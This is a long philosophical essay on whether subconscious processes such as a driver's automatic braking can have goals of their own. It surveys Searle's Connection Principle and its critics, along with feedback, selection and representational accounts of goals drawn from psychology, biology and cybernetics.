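# Can a subconscious process have goals of its own?

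## What it means for a process to have a goal

People achieve many of their goals through processes they are unaware of at the time. For example, a driver on her way to work may brake at a red light while thinking about a meeting, and a minute later be unable to say whether the light was red. Yet something in her registered the light and pressed the pedal in time and about hard enough. We could say that the braking process had a goal, which was to stop the car at the line. We could also say that the only goal was the driver's, to arrive at work safely, and that the braking served it.

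People speak of wants and aims in things that are not obviously thinking, such as a habit, a reflex, a repressed wish or a part of an AI system. Philosophers, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have all proposed ways to decide when to describe such things as having goals, but they often mean different things by "goal".

### The driver who does not notice

The philosopher David Armstrong, in a passage that Futility Closet (2019) reprints, described how a driver on a long journey can suddenly realise that he has been driving for miles, perhaps working the brake and clutch, without being aware of any of it. Armstrong thought that such a driver must perceive the road, because otherwise the car would be in a ditch, but that he is not aware of perceiving it.

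Hyman, Sarb and Wise-Swanson (2014) point out in *Failure to see money on a tree* that a driver who remembers nothing of a trip may never have been aware of the road, or may have been aware of it and forgotten it immediately. They placed a signboard on a campus path and questioned walkers fifteen feet beyond it. Nobody walked into the board, but among those who agreed to answer, 37% of phone users and 17% of other walkers did not know they had passed one. Quick forgetting could still account for that, so the researchers then clipped dollar bills to a branch hanging over a path at head height. Everyone had to move their head to miss the branch, and only 12 of 396 walkers hit it. Just 6% of phone users and 20% of the others stopped to look at the money or take it. Walking past a dollar is a crude sign of not having seen it, but together the two studies make it likely that people steer around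 things without becoming aware of them. In *Walking Without Awareness*, a 2019 study, 53.8% of participants had not noticed a signboard that none of them had bumped into.

In *Does Familiarity breed inattention*, Charlton and Starkey (2012) had 29 people drive the same simulated road repeatedly, most of them for 20 sessions over three months. The drivers reported less and less of what they passed, and none remarked on it when a large farm silo disappeared. But they got better at spotting the one model of car that the experimenters had asked them to look for, picking it out at about 44 metres in the fifth session and at more than 140 by the tenth. Charlton and Starkey (2013) report in *Driving on familiar roads* that practice also made the drivers more sensitive to changes in the road features that matter for guiding the vehicle. They explain these results by a conscious "operating" process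 and an unconscious "monitoring" process, which compares the incoming scene with stored representations of earlier drives. As long as scene and memory match, monitoring alone can do most of the driving.

*Embodied Intelligence* treats braking as conscious. It uses a computer model of the mind to describe a commute in which the driver follows the car in front automatically but consciously selects each press of the brake. This example illustrates the model and is not based on measurements of drivers. Osborn and Blackmore (2006), in *Toward a Science of Consciousness*, raise the more radical possibility that there may be no fact about what a driver was conscious of until somebody asks. They interrupted 17 people during a driving game, sometimes with a light on the screen and sometimes with a buzzer in the headphones, and asked what they had just been aware of. If people settle the matter only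 when asked, the light should have drawn more answers about driving than the buzzer did. The figures were 58% for the light and 55% for the buzzer, which is no real difference, so the test did not support the idea.

Automaticity also comes in degrees, as Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) stress, and a habitual act can be automatic in one respect and not in another. We assume that the driver's braking in this example is clearly automatic. It is a *subconscious* process in the sense that she cannot report it while it runs.

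### Goals, functions and borrowed purposes

*Goal* here means an end that a system pursues. Accounts differ on whether something in the system must represent that end and whether the end must be able to become conscious, so this definition leaves both questions open.

A *function* is what a thing is for. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, illustrates how this differs from a goal with a stag's antlers. It makes sense to ask what the antlers are for, but not what their goal is. For living things, the philosopher Millikan (2021), in *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes*, identifies a mechanism's proper functioning with doing the jobs natural selection selected it for. A mechanism can have such a job and seldom do it. The eyeblink reflex has the function of protecting the eye even though, as Millikan (1995) observes, it may go off uselessly many times for every time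 it keeps something out.

When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two usually coincide, but not always. Okasha uses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, correcting its biology. Freshwater plankton move up and down through the day in response to light, and Wright took their goal to be a roughly constant light level. The behaviour probably evolved because it brought some advantage that goes along with light level, such as safety from predators. If so, its function differs from its goal.

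A *derived purpose* is an end that a process or object serves only because something else has a goal. A brake pedal is for slowing the car only because engineers and drivers want cars that slow down. A heart also has a function, but that function doesn't depend on anyone's goal, unless one counts natural selection as having goals, which biologists do not. So a function need not be a derived purpose, and showing that the braking process has a function does not by itself show that its end derives from the driver's goals.

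A *representation* is an inner state that stands for something, roughly as a map stands for a town. A goal representation stands for an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. The driver's idea of being at her desk by nine is a goal representation. If the usual road is closed, she takes another, but the outcome she has in mind stays the same.

It is less clear whether the braking involves anything of this kind. *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (Castelfranchi, 2022) also uses the example of a red light. A learner decides to stop at it. With practice, stopping becomes automatic, and the original purpose remains but is inactive and implicit. If an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on, the routine no longer fits, and the driver has to decide again.

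Castelfranchi's scheme allows three readings of a practised driver's stop at a traffic light. The stop might be goal-driven in the full sense, in which case some process compares the wanted state (car stationary) with the actual one and looks for an action that will close the gap. It might merely serve a function, with nothing in the driver representing the result. Between these is what he calls an anticipatory classifier. Seeing the light triggers both the braking and an expectation that the car will slow, and the link grows stronger if it does. The expectation represents an outcome and need not be conscious, but the light triggers the action, rather than the aim. Castelfranchi calls such expectations "proto-goals" rather than goals. Other writers use the word "goal" more broadly, and much of the disagreement about automatic behaviour is about this middle case.

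The last pair of terms concerns who or what pursues a goal. A *personal* description is about the whole individual, and a *subpersonal* one is about some part. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction in 1969. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the examples of a person recognising a famous painting and the early visual system estimating depth from the differences between the images in the two eyes. The same event can be described both ways, as a driver stopping at a light or as her motor system moving her right leg.

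### Four questions in one

To ask whether the braking process has a goal or only serves one is to ask several things at once:

- Does anything inside the driver represent the end, the stationary car?
- Could that end become conscious, for instance if she turned her attention to it?
- Does the end depend on a further goal, such as arriving safely?
- Does the end belong to the driver, or to some part of her?

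For the braking, the question about consciousness is the easiest to answer, since a word from a passenger would make her aware of what she was doing and why. The question about representation is open, for the reasons illustrated by Castelfranchi's middle case. The question about dependence is harder than it looks, because she certainly learned to stop at red lights to be safe and keep her licence, but it does not follow that the habit still depends on those wants. As for ownership, it sounds natural to say that she stopped, but much less natural to say that she meant to.

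The four answers do not always go together, so a goal need not be either the conscious, represented, independent goal of a person or the blind, borrowed purpose of a part.

A mental state may belong to a person who is not conscious of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes someone whose desire for a new inkstand makes him move so clumsily that he destroys the old one, though the desire has no effect on his thoughts or feelings. If there are such desires, they are the man's own. Freud and his contemporaries also attributed wishes that introspection could not reach to the person, not to some mechanism in the brain, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Similarly, most people believe that oranges are not green without ever having thought about it, and most English speakers say "cute old purple house" and never "purple old cute house" without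 knowing that they follow a rule. One test of ownership that does not rely on consciousness is whether a capacity is suitably integrated into the person's behaviour. It remains unsettled how much integration is enough and whether reflex-like behaviour counts, so it is unclear whether an unnoticed press of the brake passes this test.

An end can also be represented in a person without being her own goal. Castelfranchi gives the example of someone who intends to open a door and does so through many small movements of her fingers and feet that she does not intend. Her motor system may well represent how far each finger has to bend. If so, it represents an end that it would be odd to call one of her goals.

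The point that matters most for the title question is that a goal can serve another goal and still be a goal. Philosophers distinguish intrinsic desires, for things a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental desires, for things she wants as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both as desires. Suppose the driver is low on petrol. She wants to find a filling station only because she wants to get to work, but she does want to find one. She looks out for signs, turns off the main road, and is annoyed if the station is shut.

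A process can have a goal even if it only serves the driver's goal. The petrol and the brake pedal both serve the driver's wish to get to work, but only the petrol involves a subordinate goal. The fact that the braking serves a further end therefore doesn't settle which of these it resembles, and the main positions differ over what does.

### The main positions

On the most demanding view, goals require consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Galen Strawson holds that any desire requires it. John Searle requires only that the state could in principle become conscious. By that standard, the driver's unnoticed aim of stopping might qualify as a goal, but the computations of her visual system would not.

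Many psychologists define goals only in terms of representation. *The Role of Goals, Outcome Expectations, and Normative Beliefs*, an article on aggression in children, uses Austin and Vancouver's definition of goals as internal representations of desired states, whether or not the person is aware of them. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) add that these representations control behaviour rationally and combine with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps starts to stretch. Abel and Ho offer this as the motivation for most formal accounts, not as a strict definition, but it gives a way to tell goals from habits, which may continue regardless of what the person learns.

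Others think that the right behaviour, or the right history, is enough. On the behavioural version, a system has a goal if it reliably reaches the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances. On the historical version, purpose comes from selection. Millikan applies a single definition of function to organs, instincts, learned behaviour, tools and conscious intentions alike. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020), a reply to Millikan, grants that intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them both have functions, but denies that having a function is all that makes an intention purposeful.

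Finally, talk of goals may be a useful way of describing a system rather than a report of something inside it. Dennett's version of this view draws no sharp line between real wanting and the "as if" wanting people attribute to water when they say it wants to run downhill. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a paper about AI systems, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Part of their case is that goals have no natural level of specificity. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its run fits all three. Similarly, the driver's braking fits the goals of stopping the car, stopping it before the line, and avoiding a fine.

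## The argument that only a state that could become conscious can be a goal

The driver's braking fits several goals equally well, and Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a reason to locate goals in the description. John Searle, by contrast, thought that there is usually a fact about exactly what a person wants. He thought that neither her behaviour nor the firing of her neurons constitutes that fact, and that we can make sense of it only through consciousness. If he is right, a process that could never become conscious has no goals, however cleverly it behaves.

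The argument rests on what Searle called the *Connection Principle*, the claim that every unconscious mental state could in principle become conscious. He defended it in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), and the journal also printed other researchers' replies and his answers to them. *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) contains a longer version of his defense.

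### Wanting water and wanting H2O

Philosophers use the word *intentionality* for the way a mental state is about something. A belief about Paris has it, and so does a wish for a drink, but a stone doesn't. Unlike Dennett, Searle sharply distinguishes real intentionality from *as-if intentionality*, such as the supposed wants of water running downhill. He thinks that without this distinction, everything would count as having a mind.

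Real intentional states have what Searle calls an *aspectual shape*, meaning that a person thinks about a thing, or wants it, under some aspects and not others. A man may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, though they are the same stuff. *The Explanation of Cognition* (Searle 1997) gives an example from driving. In a British car, following the rule of keeping left and following the rule of keeping the steering wheel nearest the centre line produce identical driving. When Searle drives in Britain, he follows only the first rule.

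The argument for the Connection Principle starts from this feature. Slightly condensed, it runs as follows:

1. Some unconscious states are literally mental. A man in a dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado.
2. These states have aspectual shapes, as all intentional states do.
3. Behaviour can't give a state its aspectual shape, because anything a man does to get water he also does to get H2O. Asking him which he wants doesn't settle it, since we would still have to know what he means by the two words.
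4. Descriptions of neurons can't do it either. With a perfect brain scanner we might be able to tell that he wants water, but we would be inferring the desire from the firing pattern by some law that connects them.
5. While he is unconscious, however, nothing is going on in his head except the activity of neurons.
6. So his belief can have an aspectual shape only because this activity could cause a conscious thought with that shape.

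On this account, an unconscious belief or goal is a capacity to produce conscious thoughts. It is like being poisonous, since a bottle of poison on a shelf is still poison when it isn't poisoning anyone. Searle calls unconscious states that could become conscious *shallow unconscious*. He uses *deep unconscious* for supposed mental states that couldn't become conscious even in principle, and he thinks there are none.

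This argument still allows for many subconscious goals. Searle describes a man whom a hypnotist has told to crawl around on the floor. After coming out of the trance, the man does so and explains that he may have lost his watch there. Searle accepts that the man unconsciously intends to do what the hypnotist said. In his view, an intention that repression or brain damage kept out of consciousness permanently would still be an intention, provided the brain state is of a kind that causes conscious thoughts when nothing interferes.

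The principle rules out goals and rules that nobody could ever become aware of, such as the rules that many psychologists think the visual system uses to work out an object's size from its distance. It also rules out goals in a being that has no consciousness at all. Suppose that engineers built such a being to look for water, and programmed it to say that it wanted water and not H2O. Searle thinks that nothing would make the words mean to the machine what they mean to us.

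### The plant and the steady eye

Searle thought that psychology needed the change that Darwin brought to biology. People used to say that a plant turns its leaves towards the sun in order to survive. Biologists now say that variations in a hormone, auxin, make the leaves turn, and that plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive. Survival, once treated as the aim that caused the movement, is now treated as a result of it. Searle calls this reversal *explanatory inversion*.

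His main example for the brain is the vestibulo-ocular reflex. When a car goes over bumps, the driver's head shakes, but the road doesn't seem to jump about as it does in a film shot from a moving car, because her eyes turn just enough to cancel each movement of her head. The reflex looks very much like the pursuit of a goal, since it works for any combination of head movements and adjusts if she puts on magnifying spectacles. A psychologist might say that she unconsciously follows a rule (move the eyes as far as the head, in the opposite direction) with the aim of keeping the image on her retina still.

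According to Searle, the driver follows no such rule. Fluid moving in the canals of her inner ear sets off nerve signals that reach the eye muscles through the brain stem and cerebellum, along two parallel pathways, one of which can learn. The reflex helps her see better, which presumably explains why it evolved, but nothing in it aims at that effect. The only goal here is her conscious one of keeping her eyes on the road.

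Searle adds that even the function of the reflex, or of the heart, exists only relative to our interests. Hearts pump blood, and we call that their function because we care about it. The inversion doesn't depend on this further claim. Philosophers such as Millikan instead base functions on facts that hold whatever our interests are, such as the fact that plants that follow the sun survive more often.

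The reflex looks purposeful and may not be, but finding its mechanism doesn't show that it has no aim, because conscious wants have mechanisms too. The psychologist Bruce Bridgeman was willing to give up conscious wants as well. In *Intention itself will disappear when its mechanisms are known* (1990), a commentary on Searle's article, he argues that purposive language about the brain is always metaphorical and that neuroscientists know it. His textbook teaches students to translate such language. For example, the claim that fish evolved complex motor systems to coordinate their swimming means that fish that happened to have more neurons in the motor parts of their brains left more offspring. Bridgeman expects talk of conscious intention to be replaced in the same way, since every seemingly intelligent process that scientists have analyzed has turned out to consist of simpler ones.

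If that is right, then neither subconscious processes nor people have goals. But the inference is weak, because seeing consists of many small steps and it doesn't follow that nobody sees. Searle himself holds that a brain's higher-level features are as real as the neurons that produce them, and one can accept this while rejecting the Connection Principle.

Another commentator, Hobbs, turns the same consideration against Searle in *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness*. He argues that immune systems and geological faults are real because our best theories cannot do without them. Scientists stopped attributing purposes to plants because the chemistry proved simple enough to explain without them. Unconscious rules may be dropped too, or they may prove as indispensable as tissues and organs. Hobbs thinks nobody knows yet. In the meantime, he treats talk of unconscious intentions as a stage on the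 way to a computational explanation.

In his reply, Searle takes this as a concession that there is no deep unconscious, and moves on to whether the brain computes anything. That overstates the agreement, because Hobbs thought one could defend literal intentionality for unconscious rules on the ground that they belong to the same system as rules that people consciously state. He didn't think it would add anything to the explanation.

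### Why consciousness?

The inversion, then, relies on the Connection Principle and can't support it. That leaves the argument from aspectual shape. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, accepts the principle but thinks that this argument for it fails. Searle grants that the activity of neurons is enough to cause every conscious state, including its aspectual shape, even though descriptions of neurons never mention aspects. So the lack of aspects in those descriptions can't show that a sleeping man's neurons are not enough for aspectual shape. Searle could say that neurons never suffice for it, but that would rule out conscious wants as well as unconscious ones. Or he could say that only the neurons behind conscious states suffice, but that assumes what he set out to prove.

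This is the most damaging objection, because it needs no rival theory of the mind. It takes away the principle's main support, though it doesn't show that the principle is false. Ludwig quotes Searle himself calling the argument "explanatory though not demonstrative".

Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, also has some sympathy for Searle's conclusion and presses a similar question. When someone consciously thinks about rabbits, what makes the thought about rabbits and not, say, undetached rabbit parts? Searle doesn't explain this. If some natural relation between neurons and rabbits determines what the thought is about, unconscious states might stand in that relation too. If nothing natural determines it, conscious thought has a supernatural ingredient, which few philosophers of mind will want to accept.

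Step 6 is also open to objection. *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle* (1995) argues that the mere possibility of a state becoming conscious does not preserve its aspectual shape the way actual consciousness would. Searle partly agrees, saying that a belief doesn't keep its conscious shape while it is unconscious, just as the bottle of poison isn't always poisoning someone. But then unconscious states have aspectual shapes only in a weaker sense, and it is less obvious that only consciousness could supply them.

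Velmans (1990) argues in *Is The Mind Conscious, Functional, or Both?* that we can learn more from behaviour than Searle allows. In his example, a chemist who drinks the liquid wants water, and one who puts it in a test tube wants H2O. This isn't quite fair to Searle, whose point is about what the desire consists in, not how we find out about it. A thirsty chemist might also well think of his drink as H2O. Velmans's better point is that any system that represents things has to code some aspects of them and leave out others. The driver's visual system presumably registers the colour and position of the traffic light but not its legal meaning, and it isn't clear why that should require consciousness.

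Searle's choice of examples also makes the problem look more general than it is. No experiment can separate a search for water from a search for H2O, since water is H2O. But most disputes about subconscious goals concern ends that can be achieved separately. If the driver's braking aims at the line, she will stop sooner when the line is further back. If it aims only at avoiding a fine, she should brake less carefully where there are no police or cameras. Such tests can't draw the finest distinctions of aspect, but we don't usually need those to say what someone's goal is.

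### Which states could become conscious?

Searle considers a possible counterexample to his principle. Imagine people whose brains go into exactly the state that ours do when we want water, and who look for water, but who can never become aware of wanting it. Nothing is wrong with them; their brains just work that way. Searle answers that their desire is still accessible to consciousness in principle, because the same brain state causes a conscious desire in us, so something must be blocking the conscious desire in them.

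Block (1990), in *Consciousness and accessibility*, imagines Less Conscious People, who are unaware of some states that we are aware of, and More Conscious People, who are aware of some states that we are not. His example is a rule of pronunciation. Many English speakers use a softer "ng" in "singer" than in "finger", and they extend the pattern to new words. If they are told that "to bling" is to look under tables, they will call a person who does it a "blinger", with the soft sound. They may be applying a rule they are unaware of. The More Conscious People apply the same rule and have the same brain state when they do so, but they are aware of it. By Searle's reasoning, something must be blocking that awareness in us. We could say the same about any process, including the reflex that steadies the eyes, so the requirement that a state could become conscious no longer excludes anything.

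Searle might say that the More Conscious People wouldn't really have the same brain state as us, but then we could say that about the Less Conscious People too. Kriegel has a more promising reading of "could become conscious", which is that the actual laws of psychology permit it. Metaphysical possibility alone would be too weak, since in that sense perhaps even an amoeba could be conscious. If the More Conscious People's psychology obeys different laws, we can't infer anything from them about our grammar. But then we can't infer anything from our own psychology about the Less Conscious People's thirst either, and Searle would have to say that they search for water without wanting any. That position is consistent, but it contradicts the answer he gave.

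Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, tried to find a version of Searle's principle that is both plausible and in conflict with mainstream cognitive psychology, and concluded that he hadn't provided one. If the principle requires only that *some* state with the same content as the unconscious one could be conscious, it doesn't conflict with cognitive psychology, because a linguist can consciously think about the rule of grammar that she unconsciously applies when she talks. To create a conflict, the principle must require that the particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious.

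But whether a state is conscious affects what it does, and what it does is part of what makes it the kind of state it is. Someone with a word on the tip of her tongue can often guess its first letter and number of syllables. When the word comes to her, she can say it. Perhaps the state she was already in has become conscious, or perhaps a different state has replaced it. Fodor and Lepore compare a whisper and a shout that carry the same message. The whisper quite likely could not have been a shout and still been the same event.

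Fodor and Lepore admit that their objection is technical, but it has a practical side when applied to goals. People often take someone's ability to state a goal as evidence that the goal was there before anybody asked, and if the objection is right, the stated goal might be a new one.

### What Searle means by "conscious"

Block also argues that the word "conscious" is ambiguous. In one sense, a state is conscious if the person can report it and reason with it. But two states could be alike in themselves while only one of them has this connection to speech and reasoning, and Block sees no point in a notion of the mental that includes only that one. In the other sense, a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to see red. Block says that if Searle means this second sense, Searle has to show that there is nothing it is like to be in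 the states he calls deep unconscious.

Block describes an experiment by Lackner and Garrett in which people listened to a different programme in each ear and attended to only one. They could report little about the other beyond superficial features, such as whether the voice was a man's or a woman's. Yet its content influenced how they understood ambiguous sentences in the programme they were following. They couldn't report understanding the unattended programme, but Block asks how Searle could know that there was nothing it was like to understand it. He makes the same point about a driver who arrives at the office on "automatic pilot". She remembers nothing of the trip, but there may still have been something it was like to see a red light and decide to stop.

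Searle agrees about the driver, though he rejects Block's distinction. He uses "consciousness" to mean only subjective awareness, which he thinks comes in degrees. When he drives on automatic pilot, he pays little attention to the road but is still peripherally conscious of it, much as he is of the shirt on his neck. He says he would crash if he weren't conscious of the road at all.

Armstrong used nearly the same observation to argue that his driver perceives the road *without* being aware of it. The absence of a crash doesn't show whether he or Searle is right, since they disagree about whether steering takes awareness. The studies of distracted walkers don't settle it either, because Searle could say that the people who ducked under the branch without noticing the money were dimly conscious of the branch. It is hard to think of a result that would prove him wrong, and Block's appeal to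 unreported experiences is hard to disprove in the same way.

### Content from somewhere else

If mental content can come from a source other than consciousness, then the Connection Principle is false however we read "in principle". Gillett (1996), in *Searle and the "deep unconscious"*, proposes Millikan's theory of proper functions as such a source. On that theory, a state's intentionality depends on what selection has fitted it to do, not on consciousness. Gillett therefore counts some processes as mental even though they could not become conscious under any conditions.

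It is a real alternative, but it may not give Searle what he asked for. As Kriegel points out, a brain that has the right causal and functional relations to rabbits has the same relations to undetached rabbit parts, so those relations alone don't seem to fix the aspect. Lloyd, in a commentary on Gillett, also raises the possibility that the things which can never become conscious are mechanisms or dispositions that manage mental contents without having any of their own. To answer Lloyd, one has to show not just that a process has a function, but that the function gives the process something to be about.

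Other philosophers instead tie content more closely to consciousness. On the theory of *phenomenal intentionality*, all intentionality comes from phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience. Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget favour a theory of this kind, and Kriegel's paper is a qualified defence of the idea behind it.

The theory makes unconscious desires hard to account for. A supporter can follow Searle and say that an unconscious desire borrows its content from the conscious desire it could become. Kriegel also considers the blunter option that unconscious states strictly have no intentionality but still explain behaviour. When a fish detects a whale and flees, its brain state carries information that brings about the flight, even if nothing settles whether the information is about a whale or about undetached whale parts. On this option, the man who clumsily destroys his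 old inkstand would be in some state that makes him clumsy, but that state wouldn't strictly be a desire *for* a new inkstand.

Piccinini, in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, considers the approach a nonstarter, because so much intentionality is unconscious and consciousness can't help to explain it. He would begin with unconscious representations, understood as inner states with suitable roles and contents, and bring in consciousness only where it is present. Mendelovici and Bourget reply, in the discussion below his post, that the representations neuroscientists talk about may be different from the aboutness we notice in our own thoughts. The two may turn out to be the same, but someone has to show that they are. Pointing out that both can be mistaken isn't enough, since in their view things without intentionality can be mistaken too.

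Dennis Polis, a commenter in the same discussion, accepts this consequence for desires. He says we can be hungry before we realise it, but until we do, hunger is a physiological state of a kind that even an amoeba might have. This is fairly convincing for hunger but much less so for the hypnotised man. He crawls because of what the hypnotist's words meant, and would have done something else if the instruction had been different, so describing only the condition of his body doesn't explain why he crawls. A supporter of phenomenal intentionality might reply that the man's intention has borrowed content, but would still need to explain how content borrowed from a conscious thought he isn't having can move his limbs now.

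### Back to the driver

If Searle is right, the driver's stop at the red light can be the pursuit of a goal even if she didn't notice the light, because she could consciously intend to stop. The stop also has other features that Searle associates with really following a rule: she can break the rule, she would drive on if a police officer waved her through, and she would regard stopping too late as a mistake. The adjustments that carry out the stop are different. Searle says that his dog, which is good at catching tennis balls, is a conscious agent trying to do something, but isn't unconsciously doing the mathematics of the ball's path. Likewise, on his view, the driver may be trying to stop, but nothing in her aims to compute how hard to press the pedal.

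Passing Searle's test does not make the driver's stop a goal, because the light might simply trigger the movement, as in Castelfranchi's middle case. A word from a passenger would make her aware of what she was doing, but this is weak evidence that she had a goal. If he asks why she stopped and she says the light was red, she may be reporting an aim that was already guiding her foot, or she may only then have noticed the light and her foot and connected the two.

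If Searle is wrong, the stop's status no longer depends on anything she could become aware of, and processes she could never notice, such as the control of her foot and the reflex that steadies her eyes, might have goals too. Searle could still be right about the reflex for a different reason, which is that nothing in it stands for a steady image. But even that isn't obvious, because he describes the system as containing feedback that corrects its errors.

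## What feedback, selection and inner representation each show

Searle denies that the reflex that steadies the eyes has a goal, even though it corrects its own errors. Some hold that having a goal simply is correcting errors, while others explain goals by what selection favoured or by what a system represents internally. None of these three accounts requires consciousness, but they differ on which processes have goals and sometimes on what a particular process's goal is.

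### Steering by error

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the feedback account to a wartime anti-aircraft device that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build, which was meant to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A clock has no such condition, since it just keeps running. A gun may serve somebody's purpose, but it works equally well when fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, has a purpose built into the way it works.

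They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they describe *negative feedback* more exactly. A thing works by negative feedback when its distance from the goal controls what it does next, so that signals from the goal hold back movements that would otherwise overshoot it.

Rosenblueth and his colleagues think people work this way too. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water selects a purpose, and the muscles then do what is needed without further instructions. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum carries a glass to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. A machine that follows a moving light behaves similarly if it corrects too strongly, because each overshoot produces a bigger correction in the opposite direction. They therefore suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

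The patient also poses a slight problem for the feedback account. He presumably still wants the drink, so having that goal can't consist in his arm successfully correcting its errors. Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that feedback is still operating in him, only badly. But some purposeful movements seem to involve no feedback while they are under way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for anything it sees on the way to alter the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues classify the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, though they also say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, because some signal must come from the goal at some time. A driver who stamps on the brake because a child has run into the road may be more like the snake than the torpedo.

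In 1977, the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel developed a version of this account that doesn't depend on any particular mechanism. Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that Nagel looked for two features. A system's behaviour is *plastic* if it can reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if it adjusts, within limits, to things that could keep it from that end.

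The standard example for the feedback account is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles adjust how fast they release water into it, until the level is back to normal. The feedback account works best in cases like this, because we can say what the end is, how to measure departures from it, and what corrects them. It applies just as well when the animal is asleep.

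### The marble and the missing stream

A marble in a bowl passes the same tests, because it rolls back to the bottom whichever way you push it. Nagel realised that nearly everything that settles into an equilibrium would also pass, and that a concept of goals that broad would not help us tell goal-directed systems from others.

His remedy was to require that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. Bedau tries out several readings of this. Requiring the system to depend on at least two independent variables excludes the marble but lets in a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature. Requiring at least two independent forces to bring the system back excludes the rubber pendulum but lets in one with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob to the lowest point. We could require the forces to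 be coordinated, but then the blood no longer qualifies, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water level and not to each other.

Nagel's final version concerns where the balance between disturbance and correction comes from. A Watt governor regulates a steam engine with arms that spread further apart as the engine speeds up. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed whatever the spread of the arms. So the balance depends on how the parts fit together, and laws of nature alone don't guarantee it. But the same is true of the marble, which will no longer roll back if the bowl breaks.

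Bedau traces these failures to the attempt to define goals without mentioning value. That is plausible for the water level in blood, which matters to the animal. It is less obvious for people, who can pursue ends that do no one any good, unless the definition also mentions what they take to be good.

The marble shows that the feedback account counts too many things as goal-directed. Okasha points out that it also has trouble with goals that can't be reached. Suppose a salmon swims back towards the stream where it hatched, but the stream has dried up. It seems natural to say that the salmon is heading for its home stream, yet it is getting no signals from the stream and will never reach the final condition that is supposed to define its purpose. We could say that the salmon *would* reach the stream if the stream were there. But it would also reach other things, such as a certain kind of water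 or a place to spawn, and we can't tell from its behaviour which of these it is after. Okasha thinks that considering what the fish would do might help, but that it's better to give up on behaviour and look inside the fish.

He has another reason for this, which I find more persuasive than the salmon.

 

People are the clearest example of things that have goals, yet they are often neither persistent nor plastic. They drop one aim for another, or give up when their first attempt fails. If we still call their behaviour goal-directed, the reason can't be that it resembles the regulation of blood.

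### What a process is there to do

The selection account explains a thing's function by its history. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits a 1973 article by Larry Wright with changing the direction of the debate. Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping.

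Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a fuller definition. Roughly, a thing has the proper function of doing F in either of two cases:

- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
- Something else produced it, and that other thing has the function of doing F and normally does so by producing things of this kind.

In the latter case Millikan speaks of a *derived* proper function, which, unlike a derived purpose, need not involve anyone's goal. Millikan (2021), in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, gives the example of a chameleon's skin. When the chameleon moves from a brown surface to a green one, the purpose of the mechanism that rearranges its pigment changes from making the animal look brown to making it look green.

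Learned behaviour can get a purpose in the same way. Suppose you smile whenever Millikan blinks, and your smiles reinforce her blinking. The function of her learning system is to pick up behaviour that brings such rewards, so her blinking now has the biological purpose of making you smile. Yet she doesn't think of this purpose, consciously or unconsciously. So for Millikan, a subconscious process can have a purpose of its own that nothing in the person represents.

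This account is best at explaining how a thing can have a function it can't perform. A diseased heart is still for pumping, and a broken can opener is still for opening cans. The account also resolves the puzzle about the salmon. Its homing has the function of getting it to its home stream because earlier salmon reached theirs, even if this one can't.

Selection also narrows down what an animal is doing. Millikan describes a mouse running across her kitchen floor, away from the cat, towards a broom and towards London. All three descriptions are true, but only getting away from cats helped the mouse's ancestors survive, so its behaviour is fleeing the cat.

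Millikan's definition has an awkward consequence. If scattered molecules happened to come together and form an exact copy of you, then by her definition the thing in its chest wouldn't have the function of pumping blood, and its scratching an itch would have no function either, because the copy lacks the right history. Millikan accepts this and compares the copy's heart to fool's gold, which has the marks of gold but isn't gold. In the real world, nothing without the right history is anywhere near as complicated and well organised as a person. Such organisation is therefore a reliable sign of function in practice, but it isn't what gives something a function.

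Her reply works better for functions than for goals. The duplicate, driving a car, would stop at red lights and look for another route if the usual road were closed. If we deny that this behavior has a purpose because the duplicate has no past, then whether it has a goal depends on something that makes no difference to anything it does.

Wright's plankton keep the light around them roughly constant, but they probably evolved to do so for some other benefit. Wright thought this benefit was a constant supply of oxygen, which Okasha considers unlikely. We can find the plankton's goal without knowing the benefit, by moving a lamp and watching how they respond. To find the function of this behavior, we have to ask how it helped earlier plankton survive.

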